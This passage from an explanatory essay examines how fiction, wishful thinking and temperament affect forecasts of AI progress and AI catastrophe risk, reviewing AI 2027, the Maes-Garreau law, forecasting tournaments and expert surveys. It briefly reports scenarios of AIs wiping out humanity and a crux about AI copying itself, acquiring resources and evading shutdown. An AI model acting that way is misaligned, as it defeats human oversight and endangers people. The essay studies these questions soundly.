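This pilot study's 20 interviews are too few to show how common any of these influences is. People who agree to talk about their reading will probably look for ways in which it mattered, and there was no comparison group, such as chemists. The interviews also show that fiction helped researchers imagine futures, not that it persuaded them a particular future was likely. Documents from the time would be better evidence than memories. *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI* (Wiscomb, 2021) uses the papers of Herbert Simon, another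 founder of the field, to argue that literature influenced his life and work, but this is evidence about only one researcher.

### Musk, Bezos and the Culture novels

Two of the richest technologists say they admire Banks's novels about benevolent machine rulers. According to the magazine Nautilus, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos cites the Culture series as an inspiration. Musk named three of SpaceX's landing vessels after Banks's starships and once wrote that he was "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks".

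These remarks are good evidence that both men like the books. To show that a belief came from a book, a biographer would need evidence that the person thought differently before reading it, or that the belief includes something they could hardly have found elsewhere. Musk's opinions don't match the novels well. Banks's Minds are kind, whereas Musk has warned for years that AI could turn on people. Banks's utopia also has almost no room for billionaires like Musk.

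The novelists Nautilus interviewed disagree about whether fiction influenced such men at all. N. K. Jemisin thinks they claim it did because that makes them seem smart. Cory Doctorow thinks fiction does inspire people who build things, but that they often misread it. He wrote his first novel to show how horrific an economy based on reputation would be, but many readers have since told him they were excited to build the technology in it. If readers can be inspired by a story's technology and miss its warning, we could know that a story influenced them without knowing what it led them to believe.

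### How a good story can mislead

In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom warned of a "good-story bias". He argued that if films and novels shape people's sense of what is realistic, people will overestimate the likelihood of futures that make good stories and underestimate that of dull ones. A machine that hates people makes a good story because it gives the hero an enemy to fight and a chance of winning. Few films show humanity dying out suddenly, without warning or a fight, because it wouldn't be much fun to watch. Bostrom thought such an extinction might be more probable than heroes defeating an army of robots. He suggested treating exciting disasters as less likely and boring ones as more likely, and thought this might raise the estimate of total risk.

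Yudkowsky made a related objection in a 2007 essay on what he called generalising from fictional evidence. People who cite *The Terminator* in an argument about AI treat it like a historical case, although a screenwriter chose everything that happens in it. Neither the film's rebellious machines nor the kind ones in the Culture novels are evidence of how real machines will behave. Yudkowsky argued that a film can mislead even people who know it is fiction, because they begin by discussing the possibility it shows. They may then never discuss possibilities that nobody has filmed.

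Detail can also make a story more convincing than it should be. In the early 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be broken off. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

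Suppose a forecast has five steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five happening is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33%, so the forecast as a whole is probably false even though each step is likely.

The ending may still be likely, because the world could reach it in other ways. If three independent routes led to the same outcome and each had a 33% chance, the outcome would have about a 70% chance. But real routes overlap, since most stories of AI disaster require somebody to build a very capable machine. If the three routes shared their first two steps, the figure would fall to about 57%.

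People can also make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance of clearing each one, or about 2% overall, but Trump won. A candidate who clears one hurdle has shown strengths that make the next one easier, so the later chances should have been higher.

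### The detail in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a story with far more than five steps. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AIs that speed up its own research. The AIs take over its programming early in 2027 and lead to superintelligence by the end of the year. In one ending, a race with China continues and the AIs wipe out humanity. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and people survive.

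The story's writers say it depicts "one of many possible futures" and that they aimed to predict accurately. They chose concrete details and numbers because claims about the future are often too vague to check. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They also planned prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

In November 2025, AI 2027 added a note to prevent misunderstandings. When the story was published, 2027 was the writers' modal year for AGI, meaning the single most likely one. Their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI had an even chance of arriving, were somewhat later. A year can be more likely than any other and still be improbable, just as 7 is the most likely total when rolling two dice but comes up only one time in six. Putting 2027 in the title made the distinction easy to miss.

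The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It found that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the other predictions were on schedule.

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| The leading company's revenue reaches a rate of $18 billion a year | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
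| Leading AI companies are worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that much in October |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | The lead was 0 to 2 months |
| AI agents impress in demonstrations but are unreliable in practice | Broadly right, though coding agents may have been slightly more reliable |

Some successes were easy. The graders admit that one long passage, on how companies train models, was already true when they published it. Outsiders have also graded the story fairly generously. The *AI 2027 Tracker*, posted on LessWrong a year after the story came out, counted 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and only 4 as behind. Most of the rest were just emerging or could not yet be tested. FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose staff had found the scenario far-fetched, wrote after a year that many specific predictions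 seemed "scarily close to our reality".

The story predicted faster AI progress than occurred, at a time when most people expected too little. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that mainly the heads of AI companies had been too optimistic, and only slightly.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues have kept revising their forecasts, which moved later during 2025 and then earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an AI will be so useful for programming that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than give it up. Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August the team's forecasts were slightly earlier still, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead,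 2026).

As of December 2026, the most important events in the story have not happened yet. The early predictions that came true make the ending somewhat more likely. In the five-step example, the chance of the whole story rises from 33% to 51% once the first two steps have happened. But those predictions do not test the step people disagree about most, which is whether a superintelligence would turn on its makers.

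The later steps also depend heavily on what governments do, which Kokotajlo has predicted less accurately than technical progress. In 2021 he published a scenario called "What 2026 Looks Like". Alexander, his co-author on AI 2027, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that a reader who missed the date could take it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the scenario's technical forecasts held up but most of its political and cultural ones did not.

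### Killer robots

The military analyst Paul Scharre has wondered whether people would fear autonomous weapons if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films. ICDS (2018), an Estonian think tank, quotes him as saying he is "continually struck" by how much the films influence the debate. Campaigners for a ban on these weapons call them "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of using science fiction to scare people.

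The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether science fiction affects public opinion of autonomous weapons in a 2018 study, which they summarise on the website Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of the weapons and which popular science fiction films and series on a list they had seen. Half answered the questions about films first, which should have brought killer robots to mind. Some also saw the term "killer robots" in place of "autonomous weapons". Neither the term nor the order of the questions made a significant difference to opinions overall.

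However, people who had seen a lot of science fiction opposed the weapons more than others did, especially if they had just answered the questions about films. Young and Carpenter found this only among the keenest fans. When people explained their opposition in their own words, most gave moral or practical reasons and few mentioned science fiction, so the researchers concluded that Americans mainly fear the weapons themselves.

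Young and Carpenter could randomise the order of the questions but not how much science fiction people had watched over their lives, and people who already worry about technology may seek out films about it. The stronger reaction among fans who had just thought about films is better evidence, because chance decided who saw the questions about films first, but it comes from a small part of the sample. This reaction matters here because many technologists are keen fans. The Helsinki studies found that fans also approve more of mind uploading, so enthusiasm for science fiction does not simply make people fearful of technology.

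In *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), Calvert Jones and Celia Paris report three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, including violence. The stories did not lower people's trust in politics, although dystopian fiction is commonly assumed to do so. The experiments tested dystopian fiction in general, not warnings about AI.

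### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

In a 2023 editorial, the journal *Nature* told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI was already causing harm. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply, quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Many critics agree, and think dramatic stories about the future draw attention away from biased algorithms, misinformation and lost jobs.

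*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short opening texts about either AI catastrophe, AI's present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed only in content. Participants then rated what AI might do.

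Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11, which could easily be chance. Whatever they had read, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than catastrophe.

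Participants saw only five headlines, far less exposure than years of films, and answered immediately, so the experiments cannot show whether the effects last. The experiments also measured opinions, but part of the critics' complaint is about money and political time. A parliament with time for only one AI bill has to choose between two subjects even if every voter cares about both.

### From stories to laws

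Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, argue that competing visions of AI narrow the policies that governments consider. They compare a text by Yudkowsky's institute on the danger of extinction, Andreessen's pro-technology manifesto, and the research philosophy of DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded. In their reading, all three treat the future as fixed unless people adopt the remedy each proposes. They see similar assumptions in laws and policies. For example, Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used 10^26 computing operations as a threshold for regulation, which they think equates more computing with more danger.

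A manifesto and a law can share an assumption without one having influenced the other. Officials might choose a computing threshold because computing is easier to measure than danger. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they do not know how the ideas reach policymakers, and suggest interviewing the people involved. Calling all three texts deterministic is also an exaggeration, since Yudkowsky's institute is asking governments to act.

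Films have sometimes led individual leaders to ask about real risks. Fred Kaplan's history *Dark Territory* (2016) describes how Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer, and asked his most senior general in June 1983 whether it could really happen. The general looked into it and, relying on people who had examined real computers, reported that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. Reagan signed a directive on computer security the following year.

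### Overrating, misdescribing and dismissing the danger

Fiction probably distorts people's idea of what the danger is more than it inflates their estimate of its size. In experiments so far, stories have raised people's estimates only slightly. The experiments can't show whether people overestimate the risk, because nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is. Campaigners find it hard to persuade people with warnings of extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that these warnings have not produced lasting public action, and that concern rises more when people hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. They suggest that this is because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to grasp exponential growth.

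These experiments could still miss an effect that stories have on nearly everyone, because almost every adult in the samples had grown up with stories of hostile machines and there was no group without that exposure to compare them with. Technologists who grew up on science fiction might be more affected than the public, but none of these experiments tested them.

The stories misdescribe the danger that researchers warn about. Skynet sends human-looking robots to kill people, whereas Russell's coffee robot could be dangerous without hating anyone or carrying a gun. A viewer who worries only about armed robots might feel safe with a program that writes code and has access to a company's computers. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars, who thought that the dominant stories mislead the public and distract it from what AI can already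 do. But the interviews recorded only experts' opinions about the public and did not measure the public's beliefs.

People also use fiction as a reason to dismiss the danger. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, criticizes Hoes for contrasting present harms with "sci-fi doom" when she announced her results. The phrase suggests that the fear came from films, although Turing and Good based their arguments for it on what machines might be able to do. It is less clear whether such labels change minds. Calling autonomous weapons "killer robots" did not make Young and Carpenter's respondents take them less seriously, but those weapons were already close to existing. A label borrowed from science fiction might do more to discredit a warning about superintelligence, which nobody has yet seen.

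## Do hopes distort forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive?

Researchers can check forecasts for wishful thinking by comparing the predicted date with the forecaster's age and, eventually, with what happens. People who hope that technology will save them from death need it to arrive while they are alive. If that hope affects their judgment, they will tend to predict a date just early enough to benefit, so older people will expect a shorter wait than younger ones.

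### The Maes-Garreau law

In the early 1990s Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her male colleagues expected to upload their minds, and that the dates they gave seemed to fall shortly before they would otherwise die. She gave a talk about this, "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea", in Austria in 1993. Her colleague Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, later wrote in his book *Flesh and Machines* that for the talk Maes found everyone she could who had publicly predicted uploading, and compared the date each gave with the year they would turn 70. He reported that the two matched in every case.

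Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine stated this observation as a law in "The Maes-Garreau Point", a 2007 post on his blog, The Technium. He named it after Maes and Joel Garreau, a journalist who had noticed the same hope attached to other technologies. In Kelly's wording, most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the lifetime of the person making them. Other writers usually use the name for a stronger claim, that the predictions cluster near the end of that lifetime.

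The evidence for either version was thin. Maes did not write up her talk or keep her data, so nobody can check how many people she counted or how she chose them. Kelly and a researcher collected their own set of predictions of the singularity and found that only half of the forecasters would live to see it by their own predictions, even on the generous assumption that they reached 100. Kurzweil, born in 1948, predicts the singularity for 2045, when he would be 97.

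People can also expect to live to see a technology without hoping for it. A 35-year-old who thinks, on the evidence, that AI is 25 years away will expect to be alive when it comes. Kelly suggests that people struggle to imagine the world after their own death, so they predict that whatever they can imagine will happen before they die. Predicted dates that cluster near the end of the forecasters' lives are therefore a better sign of wishful thinking than dates that fall anywhere within their lifetimes.

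### Testing the law on 95 predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the law on 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which researchers at Yudkowsky's institute had collected. Of these, 95 gave or implied a date for AI of roughly human ability. Armstrong reduced each to a single year. If a forecaster gave a range, he used the midpoint, and if they gave a year by which AI had a 50% chance of arriving, he used that year. If they predicted only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used their date unchanged.

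Kaj Sotala first checked 65 predictions for which he knew the forecaster's age or could tell that the forecaster would be dead by the predicted date. Assuming that everyone would live to 80, he found that 31 of the predictions fell within the forecaster's lifetime and 34 fell after it. When he kept only each person's earliest prediction, 19 of 46 fell within the forecaster's lifetime. Most of these people did not expect to live to see human-level AI, so even Kelly's weaker version of the law did poorly.

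Sotala then calculated the gap between the predicted date and the forecaster's expected death for 37 of the predictions. The gaps ran from 41 years before death to 184 years after it. Armstrong's post *AI timeline predictions* reports that only 6 of the 37 (16%) came within five years of the expected death, on either side. That is about what chance would produce, since 21 of the predictions fell within 20 years of the expected death, and an even spread would put between five and six of those within five years. The published paper used 55 predictions and found 12 (22%) within five years.

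*The Maes-Garreau Law*, a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, used another version of the same data to compare forecasters' ages with how long they thought AI would take. If everyone expected AI on their own 80th birthday, a 30-year-old would predict a wait of 50 years and a 70-year-old a wait of 10, and the correlation between age and wait would be −1. The actual correlation was −0.017, so older forecasters expected AI almost no sooner than younger ones did.

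This is good evidence that forecasters in general did not choose dates for human-level AI to suit their own lifespans. It can't rule out that a hopeful minority did, because their effect could easily go unnoticed in a few dozen predictions, some of them for dates centuries away. Armstrong worked at Bostrom's institute and Sotala at Yudkowsky's, so both had reason to welcome a result that cleared transhumanists of wishful thinking. But they published their data, so others could check it.

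The result is weaker evidence about predictions of uploading, and Maes did not keep the only reported count of those. As AI Impacts points out, human-level AI would not in itself save anyone from death, whereas uploading might, so the fear of death could affect predictions of uploading more strongly. But the colleagues Maes described thought the first superhuman AI would work out how to upload people almost immediately, so for them the arrival of AI also meant an escape from death. If the database had included many people like them, it should have shown some clustering.

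Armstrong and Sotala found more support for a different pattern. Over a third of the predictions put AI between 16 and 25 years away, and the 15 predictions that had failed by 2012 had allowed for similar waits. A date about 20 years away makes a researcher's work sound important, but nobody can prove it wrong until late in the researcher's career. The motive would be reputation rather than immortality. Armstrong and Sotala call the pattern only weak evidence that experts prefer such dates, and people may also pick 20 years because it sounds neither soon nor distant.

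### Who makes predictions, and who works on general AI

The 2012 paper also reported that experts and non-experts gave almost the same dates, which suggested that expertise did not help in making these forecasts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that finding to a misread spreadsheet. One column recorded how each forecaster had reached a date. Armstrong and Sotala took the entry "expert authority" to mean that the forecaster was an expert, but it meant roughly that the prediction relied on an expert's intuition. As a result, Good, Moravec, Kurzweil and Brooks each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake. The mistake does not affect their test of the Maes-Garreau law, which did not use that column.

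When Armstrong sorted the predictions by what the forecasters did for a living, the groups looked quite different.

| Forecasters | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

People who had chosen to work on AGI predicted arrival dates closer to those of futurists than those of other AI researchers, though Armstrong warns that the data are "incredibly sparse".

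Career choice could produce this difference without any wishful thinking. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 computer science students think AGI is 20 years away and the other 700 think it is 60 years away. If half of the first group and one in twenty of the second decide to work on AGI, the field gains 150 people who expect it in 20 years and 35 who expect it in 60. About four in five of these new entrants expect AGI in 20 years, compared with three in ten of all the students, even though nobody has changed their mind.

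The same thing can happen when people decide whether to speak. A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that people are more likely to discuss the arrival of AI in public if they think it is near, so published predictions will lean early. Surveys reduce this problem by asking people who would not otherwise have said anything, though some of them will decline to answer.

The average date given by people building AGI is weaker evidence than it looks, because many who expected AGI later chose not to work on it. Those who joined the field because they thought AGI was close may still be right.

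### How recent forecasts turned out

Muehlhauser (2016) describes a common argument that because people have repeatedly overhyped AI, we should expect them to be doing so again. Some predictions did fail, such as Turing's in 1950 that by 2000 computers would do well at passing for human in short conversations. But human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so a list of failed predictions of its arrival compiled that year could only include ones that were too early.

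The Forecasting Research Institute has tested more specific forecasts. Its 2022 tournament rewarded accurate predictions and persuasive arguments about threats to humanity. Some of the 169 participants were experts on those threats. Others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that 38 of the 172 questions now have known answers, on subjects including AI, nuclear weapons and renewable energy. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38.

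Superforecasters and experts differed more on AI. A summary by Longterm Wiki reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the advances in AI that later took place, while experts had given them 24.6%. Looking only at events that happened makes any forecaster seem too cautious. Someone who gives ten events a 10% chance each, and sees one of them occur, has judged well. The figures are better evidence that experts expected more progress than superforecasters did, and were closer to what happened, than that either group was too cautious.

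In October 2026 Todd scored a wider range of forecasts, including his own, against the previous 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. The table gives some of his examples.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
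| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |
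| Large effects on employment and economic growth | Most forecasters: none yet | None yet |

The mathematics forecast was the least accurate. In December 2024, the researchers, who had published at leading AI conferences, thought AI was three decades away from solving a problem that it solved less than two years later. Todd himself had given it a 7% chance of doing so by the end of 2027.

Todd's timing favours his conclusion a little. A forecast for the end of 2026 is shown to be too low as soon as AI passes it, even in October, but nobody can show that one is too high until the year is over. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies may prove too high. But the gap between 32% and 94% is too large for timing alone to explain.

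Forecasts over a shorter period have also done better than Todd's headline suggests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey respondents' median forecasts for 2025 with the results. Respondents expected AI to score 40% on FrontierMath, and it scored 40.7%. They expected 60% on a test of simple computer use, and it scored 72.6%. Their largest error was on a cybersecurity test, where they expected 62% and AI scored 82%. So they predicted one year of progress fairly well, and when they were wrong, they underestimated it.

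Most errors in recent forecasts came from expecting too little progress, whereas hope would have led people to expect too much. The heads of AI companies were the exception, predicting too much too soon, but Todd writes that you would have done well to take their predictions for the next six months and allow six to 18 months instead. Motives could still have affected the people who expected too little. Bengio's account of his own motivated reasoning suggests that some researchers would predict too late a date for advanced AI.

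### Dates for AGI itself

Forecasters who predict AI results on mathematics and programming tests get quick feedback, which Armstrong and Sotala describe as one of the main conditions for good expert judgment. Nobody has had such feedback about the arrival of AGI, so forecasters who predict test results well may not predict AGI's arrival well.

The Forecasting Research Institute now asks about both in a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which follows the views of AI experts, superforecasters and the public over three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) sets out the first results. The panel had reached its eighth round by June 2026, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the results of that round. One question was when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens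 this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

Those dates were 24 and 21 years away, inside the range that Armstrong and Sotala had found popular in 2012. This could be a coincidence, or people may still be choosing a date that feels neither reckless nor irrelevant. The panel's caution about recent progress is a reason to suspect that 2050 is too late. But the question sets a very high standard, because a single profession that was hard to automate would delay the date, however well AI did in the others.

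### Anthropic's staff and the American public

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares people who build AI with people who mostly do not. In August 2026, Anthropic, which published the research, asked its own staff and a sample of American adults largely the same questions. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults answered.

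Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, but only 5% of American workers expected this of their own jobs. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

Sacher and colleagues think the groups have had different experiences of AI. Among Americans who use AI at work, 26% said it cuts the time needed for a well-suited task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. Many of the staff write software, which AI does especially well. A programmer who expects AI to take over most of their work and a nurse who expects it to take over very little of theirs could both be right.

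That explanation works less well for the question about Nobel-level discoveries, because both groups were predicting the same event. Here the staff may know more about how quickly AI is improving. They may also have wanted to believe in their employer's future, as many owned shares in the company, which was preparing to go public. Or they may have joined because they already expected such discoveries. Those most excited about AI may also have been the most willing to fill in the survey.

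So far, events have supported the staff's answer. The month after they gave it, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, which is at least comparable in difficulty to Nobel Prize-winning work. But even if the staff are right, that would not show how they reached their answer, since people can hope for something for selfish reasons and still get it.

### Knowledge, stake and enthusiasm

If insiders expect faster progress because they know more, they should also be more accurate. Todd's ranking fits this, with company leaders most accurate, followed by AI experts, then superforecasters and the public. But anyone who always expected rapid progress would have done well over the same 18 months, whatever they knew. The evidence that insiders know more would be stronger if they had also predicted where progress would be slow. Expertise did not help the AI researchers who predicted a major mathematical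 discovery in 2054.

If money were the main cause, people in the AI industry should expect faster progress than equally well-informed people outside it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), experts predicted much faster progress than the public, but the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals did not differ systematically. This is some evidence against money as the main cause, because most economists gain little from an early arrival of AGI. The comparison is imperfect because "industry professionals" is a broad group, and few of its members can have as much to gain as a chief executive or an early employee of Anthropic.

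Company leaders do have that much to gain, and their forecasts were slightly too early. This fits the charge that money affects their judgment, but they could also be making the common mistake of underestimating how long their own projects will take. Armstrong and Sotala note that managers are often good at estimating how long a project will take, as long as they are not directly involved in it, and company leaders are directly involved in the models they announce.

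Enthusiasm is harder to isolate. AI Impacts suggested checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner. The Anthropic survey comes close to this test. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. Those who expected faster progress therefore also predicted something most people would find unwelcome. This is only partial evidence against wishful thinking, because someone can accept temporary unemployment for the sake of a much better world.

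Some of the earliest predicted dates also come from people who dread the result. Kokotajlo, whose scenario AI 2027 has an ending in which AI kills everyone, until recently gave a 50% chance that by 2029 AI systems would be so good at research that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up the AI systems. In November 2026 he and his colleagues brought the date forward. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI development.

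Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast because of an estimate by METR, which tests AI models. METR thought Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times the old pace, so the estimate is a rough basis for a precise date. Lifland and colleagues also say that they published quickly because the subject was urgent, and that their modelling may contain errors.

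People who fear AI have a motive to predict it early, because a disaster due next year attracts more attention than one due in 2050. Hope and fear could therefore both make forecasts earlier, and an early date alone doesn't show which emotion influenced a forecast, or whether either did. Researchers could learn more by recording people's hopes and fears first, then checking their short-term forecasts against what happens. If the most hopeful and the most fearful people both predicted advances too early, while indifferent people with the same knowledge did not, emotion would be the most likely cause.

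### Accuracy about capability and accuracy about danger

A forecaster who has been right about what AI can do may still be wrong about how dangerous it is. An engineer who predicted in 1910 that airliners would cross the Atlantic by 1940 would have been right, but could still have misjudged how often they would crash. Crash rates depended on engine failures, weather, training and regulation, which the engineer did not need to understand to get the date right.

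Some of the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament were about AI's performance in tests. None of the 38 could show whether people would keep control of a superintelligence, because none existed. Superforecasters' errors about the speed of progress therefore don't show that their low estimates of the risk of catastrophe are wrong, but those errors do weaken any estimate that relied on AI staying weak for decades. Company leaders have a better forecasting record, but that doesn't make them reliable judges of safety.

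The arrival date matters to safety in one respect, because it determines how long people have to prepare. A government that plans for AGI in 2050 and gets it in 2030 loses twenty years for testing safeguards and agreeing on rules, however large the danger turns out to be.

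## Does temperament or evidence explain disagreement about the danger?

People who agree about how capable AI will become can still disagree widely about whether it will destroy humanity. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion hardly moved either group. They may have differed in the evidence they relied on or in temperament, meaning the personality and habits of thought people bring to any evidence. In 2023 the institute ran a second project to investigate the reasons for the disagreement.

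### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned researchers

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why, and what evidence would bring their views closer. A later version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

The organisers chose 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, from the tournament participants who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. They also recruited 11 AI safety researchers and other researchers familiar with AI, whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. They began their search for this concerned group with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports work on AI safety and paid for the study. Its staff also recommended some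 of the sceptics' background reading.

Because the organisers picked people who disagreed strongly, the results cannot show how common either view is. The sceptics had also kept their low estimates through a tournament in which participants repeatedly tried to persuade each other, so they may have been unusually hard to convince.

For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants debated on an online forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which meant extinction or a collapse that left humanity very few in number or very poor for at least a million years.

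The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously. Many adversarial collaborations end without a clear change of mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in one, found that about 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

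### Whether they understood each other

After the 2022 tournament, some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly heard the case for worrying about AI. Others thought the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them. If either explanation was right, long discussion between the superforecasters and the experts should have narrowed their disagreement.

At the end of the 2023 project, participants listed the three best arguments on each side. For the sceptical side, the concerned group wrote that extinction would need many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. For the concerned side, the sceptics wrote that nobody knows how to make AI reliably pursue the goals people intend, that progress had been faster than expected, and that competition makes companies careless. Each list closely matched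 the one that side had written for itself.

Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence that misunderstanding was not the main problem. But people can summarise an argument without understanding why others find it compelling, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

### What would change their minds by 2030

The two groups may agree on what dangerous AI would look like and disagree only about whether it will appear soon. If so, their views should converge over the next few years. To test this, the participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change the mind of one or both sides. For each promising question, they estimated how likely an event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The table gives the median answers for six events. The sceptics started with a median estimate of 0.1% for the chance of catastrophe,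 and the concerned group started with 25%.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, or a similar group, finds that leading AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the real world | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
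| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical way to make AI pursue intended goals | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |
| AI solves new mathematics problems | 20% | 0.12% | 10% | 20% |

The first question was the best crux. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with two participants they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.2% and would hardly change that whatever METR found. Yael put it at 22.9%, and would move to 30.5% if METR found these abilities and to 19.4% if it did not. The gap between them, initially 22.7 points, would therefore widen to about 30 in the first case and narrow to about 19 in the second. Their combined forecasts give a 22% chance that METR finds the abilities, so the expected gap is about 21.7 points,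 one point smaller than before. On the researchers' measure, which uses a logarithmic scale, the crux closes about 5% of the gap.

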